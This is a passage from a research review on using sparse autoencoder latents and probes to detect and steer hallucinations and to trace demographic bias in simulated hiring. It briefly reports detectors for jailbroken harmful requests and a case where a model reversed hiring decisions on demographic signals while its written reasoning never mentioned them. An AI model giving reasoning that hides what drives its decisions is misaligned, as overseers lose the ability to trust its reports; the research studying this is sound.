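Cavus and colleagues repeated the experiment on two small Gemma models. Detection worked again, but the selected neurons were largely interchangeable. Of 22 neurons the method selected in one model, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it did not select, and none was selected for all three sets of questions. A detector can therefore work well even if another run of the same method would not select the same neurons.

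The most practical work uses plain probes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used one to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They prompted models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each entity by web search. Using those labels, they trained the probe to score every token from the activations at a late layer. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when they also trained small adjustments to the model's weights. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71.

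The accuracy of the labels limits these results. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84 per cent of 50 entities. In a separate test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities.

Near-perfect scores usually come from easier set-ups. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00 for plain probes on three models and four benchmarks, including 0.998 on HaluEval. The benchmarks supplied both the true and the false answers, and the models only read them. A similar probe scored 0.79 on HaluEval in Chen and colleagues' comparison, where the graders judged Gemma's own responses. The models also differed, but detecting a false statement in supplied text is probably easier than detecting a model's own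 mistake.

### Latents compared with plain probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether classifiers built from a few latents need less data and cope better with unfamiliar inputs than probes on raw activations, as they should if latents correspond to the concepts a model uses. Their 113 classification tasks included judging whether an answer to a science question was correct. They picked whichever of several methods did best on validation data, then tested it on new examples. Adding latent-based classifiers to the set of methods slightly lowered average performance. It also didn't help when training data was scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, plain logistic regression did better than the latent-based classifiers.

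Much of the apparent advantage of max-pooled latents came from using the whole text. On 60 of the tasks, pooled latents beat a plain probe on the last token 20 per cent of the time, up from about 2 per cent without pooling. When the researchers let the plain probe combine tokens too, using learned weights, the figure fell to 9 per cent.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for harmful requests. They trained detectors on requests disguised with certain jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A plain probe scored above 0.999. Single latents were clearly worse. Small groups of latents did almost as well as the probe on data like the training data but fell behind on the new jailbreaks, the reverse of what the team had predicted. They fell behind partly because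 the autoencoder had lost information. When a plain probe was trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, it scored almost the same on data like the training data but about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new jailbreaks.

The team scaled back its research on sparse autoencoders, though it still expected them to help debug unexplained failures. They had already helped it find a flaw in its data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar flaws in data, but then found the same flaws by running a plain probe over a large body of text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

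*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that plain probes can also fail on unfamiliar combinations of features when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. It proposes using sparse coding, which runs a new search for the few features that best explain each activation, whereas an autoencoder relies on a fixed encoder. In a toy problem with three features, sparse coding recovered all of them, while even autoencoders trained with the right answers failed on a combination they had not seen.

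Some detectors, such as those of Xiong and Chen, do beat plain probes at finding hallucinations. But neither comparison includes a probe that combines tokens with learned weights, the baseline that removed much of the advantage in the earlier study. For detection alone, a plain probe is still the baseline that other methods need to outperform. Latents are more useful for finding out what a detector is responding to.

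### How often a flag is right

AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are, but the value of a warning does. The best detectors of Obeso and colleagues caught about 70 per cent of invented entities in long answers while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the real ones. Suppose a detector with these error rates checks 1,000 short answers, of which 5 per cent are hallucinated. It catches 35 of the 50 false answers and also flags 95 of the 950 true ones. Of its 130 flags, 35 are correct, or 27 per cent. In general, if a share π of answers is false, the detector catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share w of the true ones, then

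share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)w)

| Hallucinated answers per 1,000 | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 88% |

The bottom row matches most of these studies, which use equal numbers of true and false answers. If 5 per cent of answers were hallucinated, a detector that caught 70 per cent of them would have to wrongly flag fewer than 4 per cent of true answers for half its flags to be correct.

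The same arithmetic applies to the labels. If 5 per cent of entities were false and Claude's error rates matched those on the planted errors, only about a fifth of the entities it marked as false would actually be false. Obeso and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing prompts that produce many hallucinations. They still consider their detectors too unreliable for production use. When they had a model stop and decline to answer whenever the detector's score was high, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

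### Predicting errors without causing them

A latent can predict errors because it responds to the subject of a question. In the medical project, a latent for explanations of rare genetic disorders was active more often on diseases the model did not know. This latent may respond only to the subject, while the errors come from the model's lack of knowledge about rare disorders.

Question difficulty can mislead researchers in the same way. Obscure facts, long chains of reasoning and unusual wording all make errors more likely, and each may activate its own latents. Those latents would separate false answers from true ones even if the model did not use them to answer.

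Answer length matters most with max pooling. If a latent is active on a random 1 per cent of tokens, the chance that it is active at least once in T tokens is 1 − 0.99ᵀ, which is about 10 per cent for an answer of 10 tokens and 63 per cent for one of 100. If a model's true answers were 10 tokens long and its false ones 100, checking whether this meaningless latent was ever active would give an AUROC of 0.77. Researchers can guard against this by comparing answers of similar length.

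Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to strings of numbers but also distinguished Obama-era headlines from others with an AUROC of 0.78.

Detectors can also work on text from other models, which is another reason for caution. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when it was tested on another model's answers. The probe used activations from a model reading those answers, so these activations cannot have caused the other model's mistakes. The probe may be detecting something any capable reader would notice, such as a citation that looks wrong.

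### Transfer to new subjects

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a detector can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples. A spurious correlation holds throughout a dataset but breaks down elsewhere, as the question marks did. A true signal holds both within the dataset and outside it. Testing on held-out answers from the same dataset reveals noise but not spurious correlations, because the held-out answers share them. Answers on a different subject, or in a different language or style, are a harder test.

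| Detector | AUROC on familiar data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 latents, Chen and colleagues | 0.93 (HaluEval) | 0.80 (TriviaQA) |
| Latents, Xiong and colleagues | 0.88 (RAGTruth) | 0.80 (AggreFact) |
| Latents, Xiong and colleagues | 0.83 (AggreFact) | 0.53 (RAGTruth) |
| Neurons, Cavus and colleagues | 0.97 (biomedical questions) | 0.63 (TriviaQA) |
| Neurons, Cavus and colleagues | 0.81 (TriviaQA) | 0.87 (biomedical questions) |
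| Plain probe, Obeso and colleagues | 0.87 (long factual answers) | 0.87 (medical conversations) |

Xiong and colleagues trained a detector on AggreFact, a benchmark of summaries, and it performed close to chance on RAGTruth, which mixes several tasks. A detector trained on RAGTruth transferred well, so variety in the training data seems to matter. Obeso and colleagues found a similar pattern with answer length. Probes trained on long answers did almost as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones, but probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

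A change in score can also reflect how hard the new test is, so the fairest comparison is with a detector trained on the new subject. The neurons selected on TriviaQA scored higher on biomedical questions than on TriviaQA, but still below the 0.97 scored by neurons selected on biomedical questions.

A latent can fail on text where its label suggests it should work, such as text in another language. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase at all.

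Successful transfer shows that a correlation is not specific to one dataset, but some misleading correlations hold across subjects. The hypothetical latent for rare surnames, for example, could predict false birthdays for athletes and false publication dates for novelists without causing either kind of error.

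## Experiments that change features to find what causes a hallucination

Researchers test whether a latent helps cause errors or only accompanies them by changing its strength while the model runs and observing how the answers change. The best-known experiments, which concern names, suggest that a model sometimes hallucinates because it treats a name as familiar when it has no facts to go with it. Later studies with stricter checks found that changing a latent often shifts an answer slightly but seldom corrects it.

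### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues first tested which names two Gemma 2 models (about 2 and 9 billion parameters) could recall facts about. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between. Some of these labels are probably wrong, because a model can correctly guess a fact about a name that wasn't in its training data, or be able to recall only facts that weren't tested.

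They then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name, where the model has read the whole name. Each latent received a separation score:

s = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

For example, a latent active on 80 per cent of known names and 10 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.7. Reversing the subtraction picks out latents for unknown names. A latent for famous athletes would score well on players and badly on songs, so the researchers ranked each latent by its worst score across the four types of name. They also excluded latents active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

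The top latents separated known names from unknown ones for all four types of entity. In the smaller model, one latent was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men", "San Francisco" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men", "Anthon" and "Turquoise Submarine". Separation scores rose until about layer 9 of the model's 26 and then levelled off. The researchers also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name latents were active more often on these titles, and the known-name latents less often.

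### Effects on refusals and inventions

In the steering experiment, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declines some of these questions without any intervention. They added a latent's direction to the activations at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. When they added the unknown-name direction, the model declined almost every question, whatever the type of name. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly.

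They also removed the unknown-name direction from the model altogether by editing its weights. For a direction d of length 1, they replaced each row w of every matrix that writes to the model's activations with

w′ = w − (w · d) d

This subtracts the part of w along d, so no layer can write in that direction any more. Refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B.

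The evidence about refusals is stronger than the evidence about invented answers. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse, and removing it prevented refusals, whereas the known-name direction had a small average effect, despite some striking examples. In one, strengthening this direction led the model to describe the non-existent Wilson Brown as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. Adding the unknown-name direction has an obvious drawback as a remedy, since it also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born.

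Part of the effect comes through attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the relevant heads, the researchers used activation patching. They saved activations from a prompt with a known name, inserted them one at a time into a run with an unknown name, and measured how much each one restored the right answer. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the point where the answer begins.

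These later heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name latent reduced that weight even when the name was known, and strengthening the known-name latent increased it. An unfamiliar name therefore seems to make it harder for the model to retrieve facts, as well as prompting a refusal.

A model can recognise a name without having correct facts about it. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, looked for similar features in Arabic. The model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and steering still worked on this false answer.

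### A circuit traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They used attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another on the way to a particular output, including the intermediate steps that plain attribution scores leave out.

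To build one, the researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It had 30 million latents and predicted the output of the model's neurons from the small number that were active at a time. For a given prompt, they replaced the neurons with the transcoder, kept the original attention patterns, and added error terms for whatever the transcoder missed. They then calculated how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the output, deleted the weak connections, and grouped related latents by hand.

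For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. They suppressed the latents for Texas and activated those for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

Researchers asked a model which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise. Without the usual chat format, the model continued the sentence with "Pickleball". As a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the graph for the apology, latents about sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" latents outweighed them. Latents that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default. Latents for unfamiliar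 names activate it further.

A question about Michael Jordan activates latents for known names and known answers, and these suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers activated the same latents on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those latents on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

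This mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the facts are missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the experiment. Several of the known-name latents were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they were suppressing the "can't answer" group. When the researchers reduced the activity of these known-name latents enough, the model declined to name a paper.

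A weak known-name signal can be enough to stop the model from declining to answer. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the "can't answer" strength is 4 minus 1.5 times the known-name strength, with a minimum of zero, and the model declines whenever that strength is above 2.

| Question about | Known-name strength | "Can't answer" strength | Does the model have the fact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
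| Josh Batson | 0 | 4 | No | Declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | 1.5 | 1.75 | No | Invents a paper |
| Andrej Karpathy, latents turned down | 0.5 | 3.25 | No | Declines |
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 0 | Yes | Answers correctly |

The Karpathy case comes closer to a diagnosis than the Wilson Brown case, because the researchers started with an error the model had made on its own and then stopped it. DeepSeek-V3 may have invented Adam Kalai's birthday in the same way if his name was familiar from his papers, but nobody has traced that error.

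The result has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successful cases. Activating the unfamiliar-name latents was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, although Ferrando and colleagues had made Gemma decline a question about LeBron James this way. Interesting effects also required changing the latents by much more than their natural activity, which suggests that the graph captures only part of the mechanism. Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it cannot show how recognition alters them.

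Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, also studied invented facts about unknown names. They extracted directions associated with this behaviour and report that steering along them changed the behaviour with minimal disruption.

### Controls for a causal claim

Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output, so researchers need to compare the chosen latent with random directions of equal size. Ferrando and colleagues used ten random latents at the same layer and strength for the refusal test, and a random vector of the same length for the attention test. If the chosen latent is no different from the ten random ones, it will still have the largest effect about one time in 11. Ten comparisons are therefore enough to support a very large effect but not a modest one.

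Another control, called a dose-response test, is to vary the strength of the change. If a latent drives a behaviour, stronger changes to it should usually have larger effects, and some effect should appear at strengths the latent reaches in ordinary use. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, activating the known-answer latents more strongly on the Batson question strengthened the hallucination effect. But Ferrando and colleagues steered with a vector about twice as long as the activation, so their test is little evidence of the effects at natural strengths.

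Researchers also need to ablate the latent on the prompt that produced the original error. Strengthening a latent for basketball might make a model invent a team for anyone, even if that latent played no part in the original error.

An intervention may reduce hallucinations by damaging the model, so researchers also have to measure its other abilities. *AudioSAE* (2026) reports both effects for Whisper, a speech-recognition model that sometimes transcribes words from recordings containing no speech. Moderate steering of 100 latents cut false detections of speech from 37 to 11 per cent, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. Steering at three times that strength severely impaired transcription.

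Changing features may reduce hallucinations without showing which feature caused them. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) selects latents by their weights in a hallucination classifier. In one version, it divides the latents that predict hallucination by a constant and multiplies those that predict its absence by the same constant. Because both groups change at once, an improvement in the output may not show which latent was responsible.

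Other repairs depend on knowing the correct answer. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes LatDefuse, which adjusts latents to favour the known correct token at the point where the model's answer first goes wrong. Its success can show that adjusting latents can correct an answer, but an investigator would not know the correct token for a new question.

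### A replication that induced hallucination

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search for known-name latents on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. The signal was again strongest in the middle layers. The best latent separated known from unknown names across types with an AUROC of 0.814. A probe on raw activations reached 0.887, and the direction between the averages of the two groups reached 0.859.

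The 95 per cent intervals overlap, at 0.731 to 0.898 for the latent and 0.823 to 0.941 for the probe, and Vicentino calls the two statistically indistinguishable. But the intervals are wide enough that the probe could really be better. In Vicentino's view, the latent contributes interpretability rather than better classification.

Vicentino tried to use the latents for calibration, which here means getting the model to answer when it has the facts and decline when it does not. Steering the single best latent did not improve calibration. Vicentino then ablated 200 latents together, 0.3 per cent of the autoencoder's total, and compared the effect with that of ablating random sets of 200. The effect was between 4 and 8 standard deviations from the random results. This looked like a success, because in earlier work with much larger sets, random latents had produced similar effects to the selected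 ones.

The result looked worse once Claude graded the answers. On questions about known names, the share of incorrect answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent, and the share of correct answers fell from 8 per cent to zero. The remainder, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30 to 23 per cent. The model was inventing more answers, but an investigator who counted only refusals might have concluded just that it had become more willing to answer questions about names it knew.

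The random comparison showed that these 200 latents were special, but it could not show that changing them would improve the answers. The loss of correct answers needs some caution, because the model answered only 8 per cent of questions about supposedly known names correctly and so had few correct answers to lose. The questions may have been hard, or the label "known" may have meant little. Still, the failure of single-latent steering fits the weaker effects that Ferrando and colleagues saw in their larger models.

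### Predicting errors and correcting them

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested separately whether latents predict errors, whether changing them influences answers, and whether that influence corrects errors. They used multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Multiple choice makes influence easy to measure, because the model gives every answer letter a score:

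margin = score of the correct letter − score of the strongest wrong letter

If the correct letter scores 3.0 and the highest-scoring wrong letter scores 3.5, the margin is −0.5 and the model answers incorrectly. An intervention that raises the margin by 0.2, to −0.3, influences the model but doesn't change its answer.

Classifiers built from latents at the last token of the prompt predicted whether an answer would be wrong with an average AUROC of 0.715. But a latent can also predict errors by responding to the format of the question, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues showed the models each question with three prompt templates and several orderings of the answer options. They rejected latents that depended heavily on the answer letter, the template, the order of the options or superficial properties of the text.

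Of about 81,000 candidate latents found without using the correct answer, some 2,200 passed this and other filters. The researchers kept the best 300, then selected 55 whose directions were suitably aligned with the scores of the correct or wrong letters. They changed these one at a time, setting each to zero or to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they did the same to random latents that were active on the test questions.

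| Latents changed | Part of the prompt | Interventions | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong | Average size of change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Random | Question | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Selected | Answer options | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Random | Answer options | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Selected | Last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
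| Random | Last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |

Changing the selected latents in the question and the options had more effect than changing random ones. It corrected about one in 530 of the wrong answers, compared with one in 1,700 for random latents. But it also made about as many correct answers wrong (36) as it corrected (35). At the last token, changing random latents moved the margin more than changing the selected ones.

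The dose-response test was also discouraging. The average change in margin grew from 0.164 to 0.268 as the researchers raised the strength from one to four standard deviations, but it grew steadily in only about half of the individual cases. The selected latents also didn't push consistently in the same direction when the template or answer order changed. A latent that favours the correct answer in one layout and a wrong one in another is very unlikely to be the mechanism behind a mistaken belief.

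Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted the HalluSAE detector to these models. Chen and colleagues had presented HalluSAE's latents as evidence that specific mechanisms drive hallucinations. In the audit, HalluSAE's classifiers scored an average AUROC of 0.775, but classifiers built from random latents scored 0.761. Changing HalluSAE's latents moved the margin by 1.76 on average, far more than changing the selected latents did, yet 3,650 interventions corrected only 5 answers and made 9 correct answers wrong. More than 95 per cent of the latents used by HalluSAE's classifiers had failed the test for dependence on format and text.

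The comparison is not quite even, because the typical HalluSAE latent in the test was active on 58 per cent of inputs, compared with about 0.13 per cent for the typical selected or random latent. The adaptation also did not search all layers for the best ones. Both models were small, and larger ones might have cleaner error latents. Even so, the audit shows that a latent can predict errors and strongly influence answers without being useful for correcting those errors.

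### How well latents steer

If latents are poor tools for changing a model's behaviour, an investigator can learn little from a failed intervention, because the tool may have caused the failure. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared latents with simpler methods of control. For each layer they studied, they took 500 concepts and tested whether each method could make a Gemma 2 model include a concept in its response to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

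Across two models, steering with latents scored 0.165 on average, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Steering with the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept, which is about the simplest direction to compute, scored 0.239. With every method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

Wu and colleagues also chose latents by how well they detected each concept. This raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. A latent that detects a concept well may therefore have no special influence over it.

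Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the benchmark had used the wrong latents. They distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which promote particular words. To tell them apart, they compute which tokens a latent's direction should favour, strengthen the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether those tokens become more likely. One latent that was active on "primary" had almost no effect in this test, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". A latent that promoted "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

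Most latents in the first half of the model had output scores near zero. Arad and colleagues got much better results on Gemma 2 9B after discarding latents with low scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small adjustments to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Latents, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
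| Latents, as tested by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Better selection closed most of the gap with fine-tuning, but not with prompting. Arad and colleagues got higher scores than Wu and colleagues even before they discarded any latents, so part of the improvement did not come from selection. In their own tests, selection raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and by 21 per cent at layer 31.

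Better labels help too. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. Steering with these latents scored close to fine-tuning but still below prompting, and filtering by output score helped only modestly. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, useful for confirming what a latent represents but less useful in production.

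*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that the latents with the highest correlation scores are not the best set to steer with. An autoencoder can split one concept among several latents, and those whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. Changing only one of the latents that share a concept could have little effect, even if the concept as a whole causes the error.

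AxBench tests whether a method can insert a topic into fluent prose, which an investigator diagnosing a hallucination does not need to do. Arad and colleagues' filter would not suit every investigation either. It tests for directly promoted words, so it might discard the known-name latents that Ferrando and colleagues found, which lie in the first half of the smaller Gemma model and act partly by changing attention.

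### Robots and driving systems

Researchers have begun to use the same methods on models that act on what they see. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Such a controller may close its gripper on empty air and then carry on as if it were holding the object. They found latents that became strongly active around these errors, and retrained the controllers to weaken them and to strengthen latents associated with success. The rate of hallucination fell by 21.7 percentage points on average and task success rose by 22.1 points, but the controllers lost about 11 per cent of the behaviours that had previously succeeded. Because the retraining changed both groups of latents and the model's weights, these results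 do not show that the hallucination latents caused the errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a more direct test on a driving model, though not to study hallucination. It measures how each latent responds when an edit to the image turns a green light red or adds a stop sign or pedestrian, then strengthens the same latents one at a time and measures braking. Latents that responded more to the edits also tended to increase braking more.

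## Matched-pair experiments on the sources of bias

Bias allows cleaner experiments than hallucination does because researchers can vary the suspected cause themselves. They give a model two inputs that differ only in a signal of race or gender and measure the difference in output. Then they look for features that carry this difference and remove them to see whether the gap closes. This approach has worked in simple classification tasks and in simulated hiring but has had little effect on realistic medical decisions. The strongest result, from simulated hiring, did not use a feature map.

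### How the design works

The matched-pair design comes from labour economics. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put language models in the employer's place. They showed each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical apart from the name, and asked whether to call each candidate.

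Only the pairs that receive different decisions reveal a gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the White-named candidate alone got a callback in 953 pairs and the Black-named candidate alone in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether two such counts, b and c, differ by more than chance would explain:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference on average, this value would exceed 3.84 in only about one experiment in 20. Here it is about 186.

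Investigators cannot assume which group a bias will favour. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that language models tend to favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones.

Once researchers have a gap, they need the latents behind it. A latent contributes only if its strength differs between the two inputs and the output depends on it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, adapt attribution to pairs by using the difference in a latent's strength:

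contribution of latent i ≈ (fᵢ on the second input − fᵢ on the first) × sensitivity of the output to fᵢ

To explain the gap between decisions on a matched pair of résumés, a latent must both differ in strength between the two résumés and affect the decision. A latent for African-American names might differ sharply without affecting the decision, while a latent for years of experience might affect the decision a great deal but be equally strong on both résumés. The gender-bias latent in Claude 3 Sonnet might not explain such a gap either.

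Matched pairs can also differ in formatting instead of in details about people. *SteerRM* (2026) uses responses with different formatting to find and suppress latents that bias a reward model, which scores responses during training.

### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues also developed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which applies similar reasoning to a whole dataset. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do equally well by learning gender instead of profession.

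The classifier was tested on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It identified the profession correctly 61.9 per cent of the time, but it answered "professor" for men and "nurse" for women 87.4 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender.

To repair the classifier, the researchers first estimated how much ablating each latent would affect its accuracy, using only the biased training data. To reduce the error in ordinary attribution, they combined sensitivities measured at ten strengths between zero and the latent's actual value. This identified 67 influential latents. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. They ablated these 55 and, in one version,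 trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

| Method | Correct on profession | Matches gender | Correct on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
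| Ablating 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50 per cent of the time. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy. Concept bottleneck probing, the main rival method, gives a classifier only measures of how closely a text relates to a list of chosen concepts. The methods in the last three rows of the table had an advantage because they used balanced labels, which SHIFT never saw. SHIFT still matched or beat the two ablation methods among them. The researchers abandoned a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

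A forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this task is too easy to show that autoencoders are useful. Ablating only the ten latents at the model's input, where activations still represent individual tokens, gave 85.6 per cent accuracy on profession and 72.3 per cent on the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 latents gave 84 and 58.5 per cent. A simpler method is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. An early-layer probe trained on the edited text reached 93.7 per cent, and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with further training.

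The post does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. SHIFT can reveal an unwanted signal that nobody suspected, whereas deleting words requires someone to know that gender is the problem. But if SHIFT succeeded here mainly by indirectly deleting gendered words, it might fail wherever word deletion fails, and only tests on harder tasks can show whether it does.

A language model may be able to replace the manual step. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used one to judge the latents and extended the test to Gemma 2 2B. Scores with and without its filter correlated at 0.81, so the filter made limited difference to which autoencoders did best.

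### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when a prompt resembles real recruitment. They gave models 111 real résumés for information technology jobs and changed the names to signal race and gender. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, and they averaged the results over all four.

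In the simple version, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its careers page. The text from Meta raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but they came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps averaged over the four instructions reached about 12 points, and some combinations of model, setting and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points.

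The bias always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused it, but the gaps were of similar size after they removed the statements. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the cause either. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

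The researchers therefore edited the activations of four open models. They took a separate, synthetic set of decision scenarios and computed the average activation at each layer for White-associated and for Black-associated inputs. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a race direction u, and they found a gender direction in the same way. For each direction, they changed every activation v to

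v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. Suppose the averages are 3 for one group and 1 for the other. The edit moves every activation to 2 along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Moving everything to zero worked for two of the models but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in all settings and under 1 point in most, even though the directions came from different prompts. The loss of general ability, measured by the multiple-choice exam MMLU, varied by model.

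| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
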